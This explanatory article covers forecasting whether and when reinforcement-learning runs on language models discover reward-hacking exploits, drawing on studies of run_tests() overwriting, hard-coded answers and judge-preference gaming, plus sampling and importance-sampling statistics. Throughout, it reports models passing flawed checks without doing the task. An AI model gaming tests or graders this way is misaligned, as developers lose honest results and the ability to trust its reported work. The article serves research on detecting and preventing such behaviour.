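# Predicting whether a reinforcement learning run will discover an exploit

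## What is being predicted, and when

Reinforcement learning is a machine learning method in which a system attempts a task, receives a numerical score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once the model can write fluent text, to improve the model at work that a program or another model can grade, such as coding or mathematics. The score, or reward, is usually an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. When a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task, researchers call this reward hacking, and an output that does this is an *exploit*.

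The problem is older than language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The program steered its boat into a lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, the program scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

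A developer would like to know whether a model will discover an exploit during a given training run, and when, early enough to act. Direct work on this question dates mostly from 2026. Nearly all of it uses small open models in environments whose loopholes the researchers planted or already knew about.

### How a run turns rewards into behaviour

A run begins with a pool of tasks and a *starting policy*, which is the language model before its first update (a "policy" is a model viewed as something that chooses actions). At each step, the training program draws a few tasks, has the model attempt each one several times, scores the attempts and adjusts the model's weights. One complete attempt is a *rollout*. Rollouts on the same task differ because the model picks each piece of text at random from a probability distribution.

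Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a coding environment that shows each part of this. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, on 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Each run lasted 400 steps, and each step used 16 rollouts on each of 16 problems, or 256 rollouts in total. A rollout earned 3.0 if its code passed the unit tests and 0.5 if the code compiled.

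The loophole is in how the tests run. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but it doesn't show that function or suggest that the model write one. If the model's answer defines a function with the same name, that version replaces the real one, and the grader calls it. A run_tests() that returns without checking anything earns the full 3.5. Qwen3-4B also wrote less blatant versions, such as tests that print values without comparing them and tests written so that its own wrong solution passes.

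The *proxy reward* is the score used in training, here the result of whichever run_tests() the grader calls. The *gold check* is a stricter test of the real goal that has no influence on training, here the original unit tests. An exploit is a rollout that passes the proxy but fails the gold check. Rollouts in which the model writes its own run_tests() but fails even that, or writes one although its solution is correct, are *attempted hacks* rather than exploits. The *hack rate* is the share of rollouts at a given step that are exploits.

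The rule that converts rewards into updates is in most of these experiments GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It compares a rollout only with the other rollouts at the same task. If r is the rollout's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, then its *advantage* is

a = (r − μ) / σ.

The update raises the probability of text from rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for rollouts with a negative advantage, and the effect grows with the size of the advantage. Suppose fifteen of sixteen rollouts compile but fail, earning 0.5 each, and one writes its own run_tests() and earns 3.5. The mean is about 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.75, so the exploit gets an advantage of 3.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If instead eight rollouts solve the problem without an exploit and eight fail, each success gets an advantage of only about 0.97.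 If all sixteen earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update at that step.

An exploit thus earns the largest advantage on tasks that the model cannot otherwise do. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with a language model judging its answers, and put the advantage of an accepted exploit on hard problems at about 2.6 times its value on easy ones. GRPO also gives one advantage to the whole rollout, so if a correct solution includes a needless run_tests() call, the update reinforces the call as well as the solution.

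In the first version of the environment, the starting policy exploited the loophole in about 0% of its answers to held-out problems. After 200 steps of training with the loophole open, the rate was about 79%, and another 14% of answers were correct but overwrote the tests anyway. The same training with the loophole closed left the rate at about 0%, so the change came from the reward rather than from a misreading of the prompt.

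A run's *recipe* is everything fixed before it starts, including the starting policy, the tasks and their order, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), and the number of rollouts per task. Because rollouts are sampled at random, runs of the same recipe can come out differently when researchers change the *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices. Wong and colleagues used ten seeds. All ten unmonitored runs ended up hacking on their standard problems, but only 60% did on an easier set.

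### Discovery, onset and dominance

"The run found the exploit" can refer to any of three events, and they may lie far apart.

*Discovery* is the first time in a run that the model samples an exploit and receives the reward for it. It can come very early. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its rollouts, or about one case every four steps at 256 rollouts a step, but hacking became dominant only after about 80 to 100 steps. In their own runs, Lyu and colleagues found that a type of exploit had produced between 234 and 804 rewarded answers before its rate rose by their criterion.

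*Onset* is the first step at which the hack rate passes a stated threshold. Results from Wong and colleagues tentatively suggest that onset can be delayed without delaying discovery, the first appearance of an exploit. When they replaced the all-or-nothing reward with partial credit for each test passed, the first exploit appeared no later, but the interval between it and onset grew. This was apparently because partly correct answers raised the group's mean reward and so lowered the advantage of the early exploits. However, the delay in onset was small and not statistically significant.

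Hacking may not require discovery in the strict sense. In another experiment, the same researchers used the gold check to identify every full exploit and discarded it before the update. Hacking still broke out in four of ten runs, because the model learned to overwrite the tests from attempted hacks that stayed in the training data.

A run reaches *dominance* when most rollouts are exploits, usually of one kind. The first exploit to take off may not be the one that ends up dominant. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, each starting policy already used two planted exploits at a low rate. In four of these six runs, the exploit sampled more often took off first. In three of those four, the other exploit, which the judge accepted more readily, took off 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300.

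Growth after onset also varies. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a preference in a language-model judge, such as one for self-praise or for certain words, and watched Qwen3-4B learn to satisfy it. Once hacking began, it spread fast for nearly all the planted preferences. The exception was a preference for a rigid output format, which the model could produce only 66% of the time even when asked directly. The paper calls growth after onset exploitability and separates it from discoverability, which it measures by the time of onset. In the terms used here, that measure mixes discovery with the early growth that follows.

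### Where to draw the line

Onset depends on a threshold, and each group chose its own. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on nearly the same run_tests() environment to forecast onset from runs that use less compute. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) trained coding models against an incomplete test suite with three known holes.

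| Work | What counts as a hack | Where onset falls |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | A faulty run_tests() written by the model, whether or not it succeeds and even beside a correct solution | First step with at least half of rollouts hacking |
| Beigi and colleagues | A program that scores at least 0.8 on the proxy tests and under 0.1 on the gold tests | First of two consecutive evaluations with a hack rate of at least 25% |
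| Wong and colleagues | A solution that passes the model's own run_tests() and fails the real tests | Exploits outnumber correct answers |
| Lyu and colleagues | A wrong answer of one of 14 known types that the judge accepts | First of two consecutive evaluations at least 5 points above the rate at step 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | An output with the planted feature, counted among high-scoring outputs | First step at which both the share of such outputs and the gap between proxy and clean reward pass their thresholds |

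These choices change the answer considerably. In the main run of Beigi and colleagues, the hack rate passed 25% at about step 164 and was about 40% and still rising at step 180. The half-of-rollouts rule would put the onset of the same run after step 180, and a five-point rule would put it well before step 164. The label matters as much as the threshold. The Qwen3-4B models described above produced 79% exploits and 14% correct answers that overwrote the tests, so their hack rate is 79% under the narrow definition and up to 93% under the one that Deng and colleagues use.

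The rule that exploits must outnumber correct answers sets a higher threshold on easier tasks. If the model solves 20% of the problems, a hack rate just above 20% is enough. If it solves 49%, the starting level on the easiest set that Wong and colleagues used, the hack rate must exceed 49%. They report that hacking came about 70 steps later on that set than on the hard one, and part of that delay may be due to the higher threshold.

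Because the choice of thresholds is arbitrary, Wang and colleagues compute the onset under 12 pairs of thresholds, take the most frequent result, and report the earliest and latest as an interval. The interval runs from step 460 to 466 for a run with a preference for certain words in medical answers, and from step 301 to 443 for one with a preference for a rigid format. The choice of thresholds matters little when hacking starts abruptly, but when it develops gradually, two reasonable choices could put the onset of the same run 140 steps apart. A forecast of onset therefore means little unless it states the threshold, the label and how often hacking is measured.

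All five definitions also depend on a gold check or something like it, which developers often lack outside experiments. Open-ended writing and medical advice, for example, have no hidden test suite. Wang and colleagues use the same kind of judge, without the planted bonus, to score quality for reference, so any flaw the judge already had remains in the reference score.

### Runs that end first

Many runs stop before the hack rate reaches any threshold. Lyu and colleagues trained for 300 steps, and no exploit took off in 9 of 21 runs that started with planted exploits on hard problems. Wang and colleagues saw no hacking in two of their eight combinations of dataset and planted preference, and suspect the model needed more steps to find and use those preferences.

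When a run ends without an exploit, its onset is unknown. The exploit might have appeared with more training, or it might never have appeared. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. The same problem arises in medical trials when some patients are still alive at the end of the study. In an invented example, three of five 400-step runs have their onset at steps 90, 110 and 150, and the other two finish without one. Leaving out those two runs gives a median onset of 110, which is too early. Recording their onsets as 400 gives the correct median of 150, but the resulting mean of 230 has no good interpretation because the true values could be anything above 400. Calling the two runs safe is also a mistake, because they may only have lacked the training budget to reach an exploit.

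Deng and colleagues take the second approach and record the last step as the onset for runs that end without one. They score forecasts by the median and the 20th percentile, which this does not distort as long as fewer than half of the runs end without onset. When more do, the comparison becomes uninformative. For the test recipe with the lowest learning rate, one of eight, they report an error of exactly zero both for their own method and for a baseline built from five real runs. The most likely explanation is that most runs of that recipe, real and simulated, finished without onset and were assigned the same onset step.

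Longer training can sometimes show whether a run that stayed clean would have found the exploit later. Wong and colleagues extended their runs on the easy problems from 400 to 800 steps, and hack rates barely changed, so the clean runs in that setting were probably not just slow. The result comes from one environment and ten seeds, though, and the researchers lacked the budget to extend their other runs.

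An exploit can also fail to spread because another spread first. Once one type of exploit fills most rollouts, the others lose their advantage within the group, and the run no longer shows when they would have spread on their own. For these reasons, the natural prediction is a distribution that gives the probability that onset has happened by each step, with some probability left over for runs that end without onset.

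### Three moments for a forecast

The earliest forecast is made before training starts. The forecaster has the starting policy, the tasks and the grader, and can do anything with them except update the model. They can sample rollouts and compare the proxy reward with a gold check, or give the grader prepared exploits and see which it accepts. Lyu and colleagues did both and recorded their predictions before training began. They sampled 4,000 answers, about 5% of what one of their runs generates. This kind of forecast takes little compute, but it doesn't show how training will amplify what it finds.

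A second opportunity to predict comes after *reference runs*, which take less compute and have already been completed in the same environment, for instance with a smaller model. Deng and colleagues allow the forecaster to use the complete step-by-step record of the reference runs and to sample from the target run's starting policy, but not to use any update, checkpoint or reward from the target run itself. Under those rules, their simulator came within 11.3% of the true median onset on average.

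The last moment to make a prediction is during the run, after its first steps. The forecaster can then examine this particular seed's rewards, the text of its rollouts, its internal activations, and a checkpoint's answers to direct questions. *Lead time*, the number of steps between the warning and the onset of hacking, limits the method. Wang and colleagues relate onset to patterns in the first 60 steps, but the earliest onset in their runs came at step 68, which would have left eight steps to react. Beigi and colleagues report a lead of about 40 steps for a score based on questioning the model.

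Beigi and colleagues tested internal activations using directions derived from a checkpoint at step 200, well after hacking had begun. A developer trying to predict whether a new run will hack would not have that checkpoint. They would need to take the directions from a reference run, and those directions may not carry over to the new one.

The timing of a forecast also determines how it can be used. Before training, a developer can still choose among recipes. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to pick four orderings of the same tasks, and in real runs hacking began on average 96.6% later than with four ordinary orderings. A developer can also repair the environment, though closing one loophole changes the forecast for the rest. When Lyu and colleagues had the grader reject one exploit by rule, another became common in all four runs. In three of them, their recorded prediction had correctly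 identified which one.

Once the run is under way, the decisions are mostly about when to save checkpoints and when to read rollouts closely. Someone who expects onset around step 150 can read rollouts closely from step 100 and stop the run at the step by which one run in five would have begun hacking. Saving the model early matters because correcting the reward later does not fully undo the damage. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to the gold reward at about step 180, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%. When they restored the flawed reward 80 steps later, the hack rate returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Their scores of the model's ability to reason about the tests had risen well before onset, so a checkpoint saved just before onset may already have learned part of what it needs to hack.

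## Measuring how often the untrained model already produces the exploit

Before training begins, a forecaster can measure the *starting hack rate*, the share of the model's rollouts that are exploits. To estimate it, the forecaster samples the model on the training tasks and counts the exploits. If the rate is well above zero, the run will reward exploits from its first steps. A count of zero is harder to interpret, because a run draws tens of thousands of rollouts, and a small sample can easily miss an exploit that will appear many times during the run.

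### Counting exploits task by task

Counting requires a detector, which is a program or a judge that marks each rollout as an exploit or not. If the exploit is code, the detector can run it. For the run_tests() loophole, Deng and colleagues run the model's version of the function on known solutions. They label it harmful if it passes a placeholder that always returns 0, rejects a correct solution, or is strictly weaker than the original tests. Lyu and colleagues, whose exploits are short pieces of text such as a lone bracket, use pattern rules instead. A response counts only if the pattern dominates it, which excludes any response with real mathematical work.

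The forecaster then samples the starting policy with the exact training prompts and the training temperature, a setting that controls how often the model departs from its most likely output. Temperature strongly affects how often rare behaviour appears. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. In the same study, rephrasing a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a rate measured on similar prompts may not hold for the training prompts.

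Sample sizes vary widely. Lyu and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 250 problems per difficulty level. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 rollouts on each of their 992 problems, slightly over a million in all, at a temperature of 0.7, the same as in training.

It helps to count exploits separately for each task and each type, and to count attempted hacks on their own, since a model can learn to hack from attempts alone. The most common type isn't always the one that spreads. In a second environment, Deng and colleagues showed the model a few example tests and rewarded any program that passed them. Among the starting policy's rollouts that passed only those examples, ordinary wrong solutions were fairly common and hard-coded answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded answers came to dominate training.

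The forecaster should report an interval along with the rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every rate that an exact binomial test would not reject given the count. For 10 exploits in 10,000 samples, it runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the upper bound is almost four times the lower. Before they planted any exploits, Lyu and colleagues found 19 responses of their 14 types in 174,760 samples, or about 0.011%, with an interval from 0.007% to 0.017%. At that rate, a run of 76,800 rollouts should contain about eight such responses, and a policy they trained for that long without planted exploits produced five.

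### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the untrained model produces the exploit at a true rate p, and the forecaster draws N samples. The chance that none of them contains the exploit is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pN reaches about 3. So if N samples contain no exploit, p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence (the rule of three).

A run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts per step draws 51,200 samples. If 3,000 samples from the starting policy contain no exploit, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, the 95% upper confidence bound. At that rate, the run would produce about 51 exploits even if the model never changed. If 51,200 samples from the starting policy contained no exploit, the same bound would still allow about three in the run.

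Wong and colleagues measured a starting rate of 0.09% for hacks and attempted hacks. At that rate, a sample of 3,000 rollouts would contain 2.7 on average, but about one such sample in 15 would contain none. Yet every unmonitored run on their standard problems went on to hack.

Ruling out an exploit takes many more samples. Suppose a developer wants the expected number of exploits in the whole run to be at most 0.05, or roughly a one in 20 chance of seeing any. The rate must then be below about one in a million, and showing this takes about 3 million clean samples, or 60 times as many rollouts as the run. That ratio is 3 divided by 0.05, so it is the same for a run of any length. Deng and colleagues' training run of Qwen3-4B takes about 49 GPU-hours including the updates, so sampling on this scale could take them nearly 3,000 GPU-hours. Even if their own million rollouts had all been clean,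 the expected number of exploits could still have been as high as 0.15 per run. However, the forecaster needs to do this sampling only once for each starting policy and can reuse the counts for every recipe that begins from it.

A smaller sample is enough if the developer only needs to find exploits that are common enough to spread quickly. Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 samples because, in their main runs, an exploit spread quickly only if at least 0.75% of the starting policy's responses contained it and were accepted by the judge. Finding no exploit in 4,000 samples indicates a rate below 0.075%, a tenth of that threshold. However, choosing a smaller sample this way requires knowing which rates matter in a given environment. The exploit that Wong and colleagues studied spread quickly from a far lower starting rate.

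### Detector errors and uneven tasks

The detector's mistakes limit how small a rate the forecaster can measure. If the detector wrongly flags a share f of honest rollouts, the measured rate will not fall below about f, however many samples the forecaster adds. With f at 0.1%, 51,200 honest rollouts would yield about 51 false exploits. The same problem affects the figures for harmful answers above. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would, after 10,000 samples per request, flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can err, but it isn't clear how much its errors add to their 74.0%.

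The problem is worst when the forecaster counts every rollout that passes the proxy and fails the gold check. EleutherAI's post *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding experiments that tracked the difference between the rewards from a flawed verifier and a secure one. Many apparent hacks were genuine but buggy attempts that passed because the flawed verifier had too few tests. Lyu and colleagues found that their gold checker matched human judgment on 99.7% of responses, and that every mismatch was a correct answer in the wrong format. Counting every response that the judge accepts and the checker rejects could therefore have produced an apparent rate of up to 0.3%, nearly 30 times the 0.011% that their pattern rules found.

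Pattern rules are more precise, but they only catch exploits that somebody has thought of, and they need testing. The rules of Lyu and colleagues flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions, so by the rule of three the rules' false positive rate is below 0.024%. That bound is higher than the starting rate they measured, so the test cannot show on its own that their 19 hits were real, but a person can read 19 responses in a few minutes. Missed exploits are harder to correct for because they are mixed in with all the rollouts that the detector passed. If the detector catches only half of the exploits, a sample of N rollouts with no hits puts the rate below 6/N rather than 3/N.

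An average rate can also hide a few risky tasks. Suppose 992 tasks have an average rate of 0.1%. If every task has a rate of 0.1%, exploits would turn up at a steady pace from the start of the run. But if five tasks have a rate of 20% and the rest have a rate of zero, no exploits would appear until one of the five came up, and then about three of that task's 16 rollouts would be exploits. If the schedule put those five tasks last, the first 60 steps would almost certainly contain no exploits.

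Three samples per task, as in the 3,000-sample example, provide almost no information about any single task. A task with a 63% exploit rate would produce three clean samples one time in 20. If 1,024 samples from a task are all clean, the upper limit on its exploit rate is about 0.3%. Deng and colleagues sampled this heavily because their simulator starts from a separate rate for each problem. They also used these rates to build training orders that put the most hackable problems first or last.

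Sampling only some of the tasks adds another kind of uncertainty. If five tasks in a pool of 2,229 are risky, a random selection of 250 will miss all five a little over half the time, however many rollouts the forecaster draws on each. The usual interval will be too narrow because it doesn't include this uncertainty. This is probably less of a problem for the exploits that Lyu and colleagues studied, since a model can answer any problem with a single bracket. For exploits that depend on the task, it is better to sample every task a few times and then use the remaining samples on tasks that have produced a hit or an attempt.

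### Importance sampling

For rates below about one in 100,000, plain sampling becomes too expensive for most purposes. *Importance sampling* gets around this by drawing from a different model, called the proposal, that produces the exploit often, and then correcting for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes rollout x, let q(x) be the probability that the proposal writes it, and let h(x) be 1 if x is an exploit and 0 otherwise. If the forecaster draws k rollouts from the proposal, the estimate of the exploit rate is

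(1/k) × the sum over all k rollouts of h(x) · p(x)/q(x).

For example, suppose that half of the proposal's rollouts are exploits, and that the original model is 1,000 times less likely than the proposal to write each of them. The estimated rate is 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.05%, and a few hundred samples from the proposal are enough to estimate it. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce everything that the original model can.

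Angell and colleagues built their proposals by steering. They took the difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples and added it to the activations while the model wrote, which made harmful answers more likely. Too much steering makes the text unlike anything the original model would write, so they mixed the steered model's probabilities with the original's and let the steered model write only the opening of an answer before the original took over. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and it could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

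The main weakness of these estimates for forecasting reward hacking is that nobody has checked the smallest ones. Angell and colleagues compared their results with 10,000 plain samples per request and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, far too low for that comparison to confirm. They also studied harmful, flattering and made-up answers, not exploits of a training environment.

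Importance sampling fails when the proposal rarely produces the exploits that the original model would be most likely to produce. A few of those exploits would have very large weights, but the sample usually contains none of them, so the estimate is almost always too low and the error can't be detected from the sample.

### EleutherAI's test on reward hacks

EleutherAI later applied importance sampling to reward hacking. It wrote coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and each problem's verifier is vulnerable to only one type. For example, one verifier skips its tests if the submitted code contains a certain string, and another leaves the expected answers where the submitted code can read them. Each problem includes a hint, often disguised as a debugging log or a note on grading, that is enough to work out the exploit. A separate, secure verifier checks whether the solution is correct.

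The researchers used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning to teach exploits to GPT-OSS-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example texts. In the group's earlier experiments, Qwen 3 models had learned to hack very slowly under reinforcement learning unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Fine-tuning gave a smoother learning curve and let the researchers run many more experiments. They saved checkpoints throughout the fine-tuning and tested them on exploit types left out of the training. Their main results use eight of those types, because two others often arise by accident from poor code.

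The proposal came from a method they call *reasoning interpolation*, which works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a second copy of the model on coding questions followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between. This copy is the donor.
2. Have the donor answer the same questions with reasoning. It still produced working exploits in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning usually showed that it meant to.
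3. Cut the reasoning from successful exploits to its first few words, and insert these words at the start of the reasoning of the model under study.
4. Let the model under study finish the reasoning and write a solution, then run both verifiers.
5. Multiply each exploit by p(y)/q(y), where y is the inserted opening, p(y) is its probability under the model under study and q(y) is its probability under the donor. Average over attempts and tasks.

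The ratio covers only the opening because the model under study writes everything that follows. Since the fine-tuning in the first step did not train the donor's reasoning, the openings should stay close to what the original model might write. The results support this. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor led to exploits in 4.1% of attempts. Openings from Qwen 3 8B, a donor from a different model family, led to exploits in 3.8%, but the model under study was about a trillion times less likely to write them. Openings from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 led to exploits in only 0.5% of attempts.

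The researchers also sampled the model directly, with 64 attempts per problem at the early checkpoints, to check whether the estimates were accurate. The table gives exploits per million rollouts.

| Fine-tuning step | Importance sampling estimate | Measured directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 |
| 6 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 |
| 25 | 310 | 11,000 |
| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 |
| 76 | 1,400,000 | 350,000 |

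In the first 15 steps, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. They became accurate only when exploits were common enough to count directly, and even then they were noisy enough to include an impossible rate of 1.4 million per million. The direct measurement at step 1 is also uncertain, since it rests on only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but its interval is far above the estimate. A developer who relied on the step 1 estimate to judge whether a run was safe would have expected less than one exploit in 300 million rollouts, when the real rate was about one in 3,400.

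### Predicting exploits from the trend

The researchers also tested whether the trend in the estimates could predict which exploits would emerge, even if the estimates were wrong. For each type of exploit, they fitted a line to the estimates from the earliest checkpoints against the logarithm of the step and used its slope as a score. A type counted as positive if the model later used it in more than 10% of its answers. They evaluated the scores by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

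| Score | AUC, data to about step 5 | AUC, data to about step 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning interpolation | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a donor from another model family | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log probability of example exploits | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Reasoning interpolation clearly beat the alternatives, but the test was easy, as EleutherAI points out. It had only 6 positive and 10 negative cases, and eight of the negatives came from a control model trained on unrelated data, which never learned to exploit. Of the 60 pairs of a positive and a negative case, 48 therefore compare the model trained on exploits with the control. A score that separated the two models but ranked exploit types at random within each would get those 48 pairs right and, on average, half of the other 12. Its expected AUC would be 0.90, the same as the result from the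 earliest data.

The AUC of 1.00 is stronger evidence because it also required the two exploit types that stayed below 10% in the exploit-trained model to score below the six that exceeded 10%. A random ranking of the eight types would do this one time in 28. But a developer watching a real run has to distinguish between outcomes of the same training data, and only those two negative cases resemble that problem. The trend is also unstable, since the overall estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 between steps 6 and 15 while the measured rate rose by half.

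To explain the low early estimates, EleutherAI examined exploits that the model produced without any inserted text. The researchers searched the reasoning before each exploit for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". Such words were absent from the reasoning for three of the four exploits at step 6, 62.5% of the 56 at step 15, and 16.7% of the 192 at step 44. Even at step 44, the first such word typically appeared 41% of the way through the reasoning.

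Most early exploits were therefore accidents, in which ordinary reasoning led to code that happened to pass the flawed verifier. The donor's openings steer the model towards deliberate exploits, so they almost never produce accidental ones. The method mostly estimates the rate of deliberate hacking, which was still tiny at that point. This may be why the trend in its estimates is informative even though the estimates themselves are wrong.

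The distinction between accidental and deliberate exploits probably matters more in reinforcement learning than it did in EleutherAI's experiment. Reward doesn't depend on whether the model meant to exploit the verifier, so an accidental exploit can get a large advantage and become more common. In the experiment, the model learned from exploits the researchers supplied and didn't have to stumble on one first. The donor also trained on examples of the exploits the researchers were trying to predict, so the method can't warn of an exploit nobody has found yet.

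### Estimating without an example, and extrapolating across tasks

Importance sampling needs the proposal to produce actual exploits. Another approach estimates an output's probability without finding an example. Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs and estimated how often a given word fragment would be the model's most likely next output, for fragments with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true values by running about 4.3 billion inputs, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls.

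Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling over inputs. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's final internal activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but both approaches beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a use for quadratic logit decomposition, because finding an input that produces the rare output can be infeasible. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produced a chosen hash, but it would be easy to estimate how often a random input did so.

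In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often estimates the probability of the rarest outputs as exactly zero, because its search finds no examples. Quadratic logit decomposition avoids this but tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, since its two parts aren't truly independent. Parulekar and Liu also proposed breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that a probability of one in a million becomes, for instance, six steps with a probability of one in ten each. This method was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but quadratic logit decomposition could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily.

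The second case is closer to a developer's situation before a training run. An estimate that is too low can let a flawed environment through, while one that is too high leads to some unnecessary checking. However, all of these results concern a single word fragment from a very small model. A reward hack can span hundreds of words and take many forms, and whether it succeeds depends on a grader outside the model.

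Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, addressed a different problem, predicting the worst case among many prompts from a small set. For each prompt they estimated p, the probability that the model's answer shows a given behaviour, and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the highest score among up to 1,000 times as many prompts.

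The tests mostly used Anthropic's Claude models, with prompts that tried to get instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to estimate the highest probability of success for any single prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the misses were probably large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

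A developer could use the same method, with each training task as a prompt, to estimate the highest starting hack rate in a pool too large to sample in full. It could help with a pool of 100,000 tasks but would add little for an environment with 992, where a developer can sample every one. The method needs good estimates for the ten riskiest tasks in the sample, which are hard to get if exploits are so rare that most tasks have no hits. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by computing the probability of one specific answer, which isn't possible when an exploit can take many forms. Their forecasts also assume that the model stays the same as the number of prompts grows, whereas a training run changes the model from its first step.

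## From the starting rate to the time of onset

A developer who knows only that the untrained model exploits the grader in 0.1% of its rollouts can't predict whether hacking will take over at step 30, at step 300 or not before the run ends. Predicting the time of onset also requires a model of how long the run takes to sample an exploit and how long the updates then take to raise the exploit's rate past the threshold for onset.

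### Waiting for the first exploit

If the exploit keeps its starting rate p until it first appears, the chance that n rollouts contain at least one is the complement of the chance of a clean sample:

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one rollout in 10,000 contains an exploit (p = 0.0001) and a run draws 256 rollouts per step, each step has a 2.5% chance of containing an exploit. Half of all runs will have sampled one by about step 27, and 95% by about step 117. About one run in 28,000 would finish 400 steps without sampling any.

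The wait varies a lot between runs of the same recipe. One run in 20 would find the exploit in its first two steps, and one in 20 would not have found it by step 117, so two seeds could differ by more than 100 steps by chance. The spread shrinks at higher rates. At the 0.09% that Wong and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B, 95% of runs would sample an exploit or an attempt within 13 steps, so the wait explains little of the delay before hacking became dominant.

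The formula ignores differences between tasks, which can make discovery depend on the schedule. The rate can also change before discovery, because updates reinforce other behaviour. A model that is learning to solve the tasks honestly may come across a shortcut less often.

### How much a single success gains

Once the run samples an exploit, its effect depends on the other rollouts in its group. Suppose that one rollout in a group of G earns d more than each of the others. The group's mean then lies d/G above the lower reward, so the success is d(G − 1)/G above the mean and each failure is d/G below it. Averaging the squared distances gives a variance of d²(G − 1)/G², and the standard deviation is d√(G − 1)/G. Dividing the success's distance from the mean by this gives its advantage:

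a = √(G − 1).

For a group of 16 this is 3.9, and for a group of 64 it is 7.9. Each failure gets −1/√(G − 1), or about −0.26 in a group of 16. (Training programs that divide by G − 1 instead of G when they compute the variance get slightly smaller values, such as the 3.75 of the earlier example.)

The extra reward d cancels out, so if nothing else in the group varies, an exploit that earns a bonus of 0.01 gets the same advantage as one that earns a bonus of 3. Increasing the group size from 16 to 64, with the same 256 rollouts per step, would roughly double the push from each rare exploit.

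The advantage shrinks as success becomes more common. If a share x of the group earns the higher reward, each of those rollouts has an advantage of √((1 − x)/x), which is about 0.48 when 13 of 16 succeed. An exploit is therefore reinforced only weakly in a group with many correct answers, and not at all when every rollout earns full reward, because all the advantages are then zero.

### From one update to growth over a run

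An advantage is a push on the model's weights, and a forecaster needs to know what it does to the exploit's rate. The exact text of a rollout almost never recurs, so a sampled exploit can spread only if reinforcing it also raises the probability of similar ones. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, describe this effect with a first-order rule. When the update reinforces rollout j, the logarithm of the probability of rollout i changes by about

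learning rate × advantage of j × coupling of i and j,

where the coupling measures how closely the weight changes that favour one rollout also favour the other. They computed couplings between correct solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to mathematics problems. Pairs that used the same solution method were much more strongly coupled than pairs that used different methods, which were weakly or even negatively coupled. Their work concerns honest mathematics, but exploits of one type probably behave like solutions by one method.

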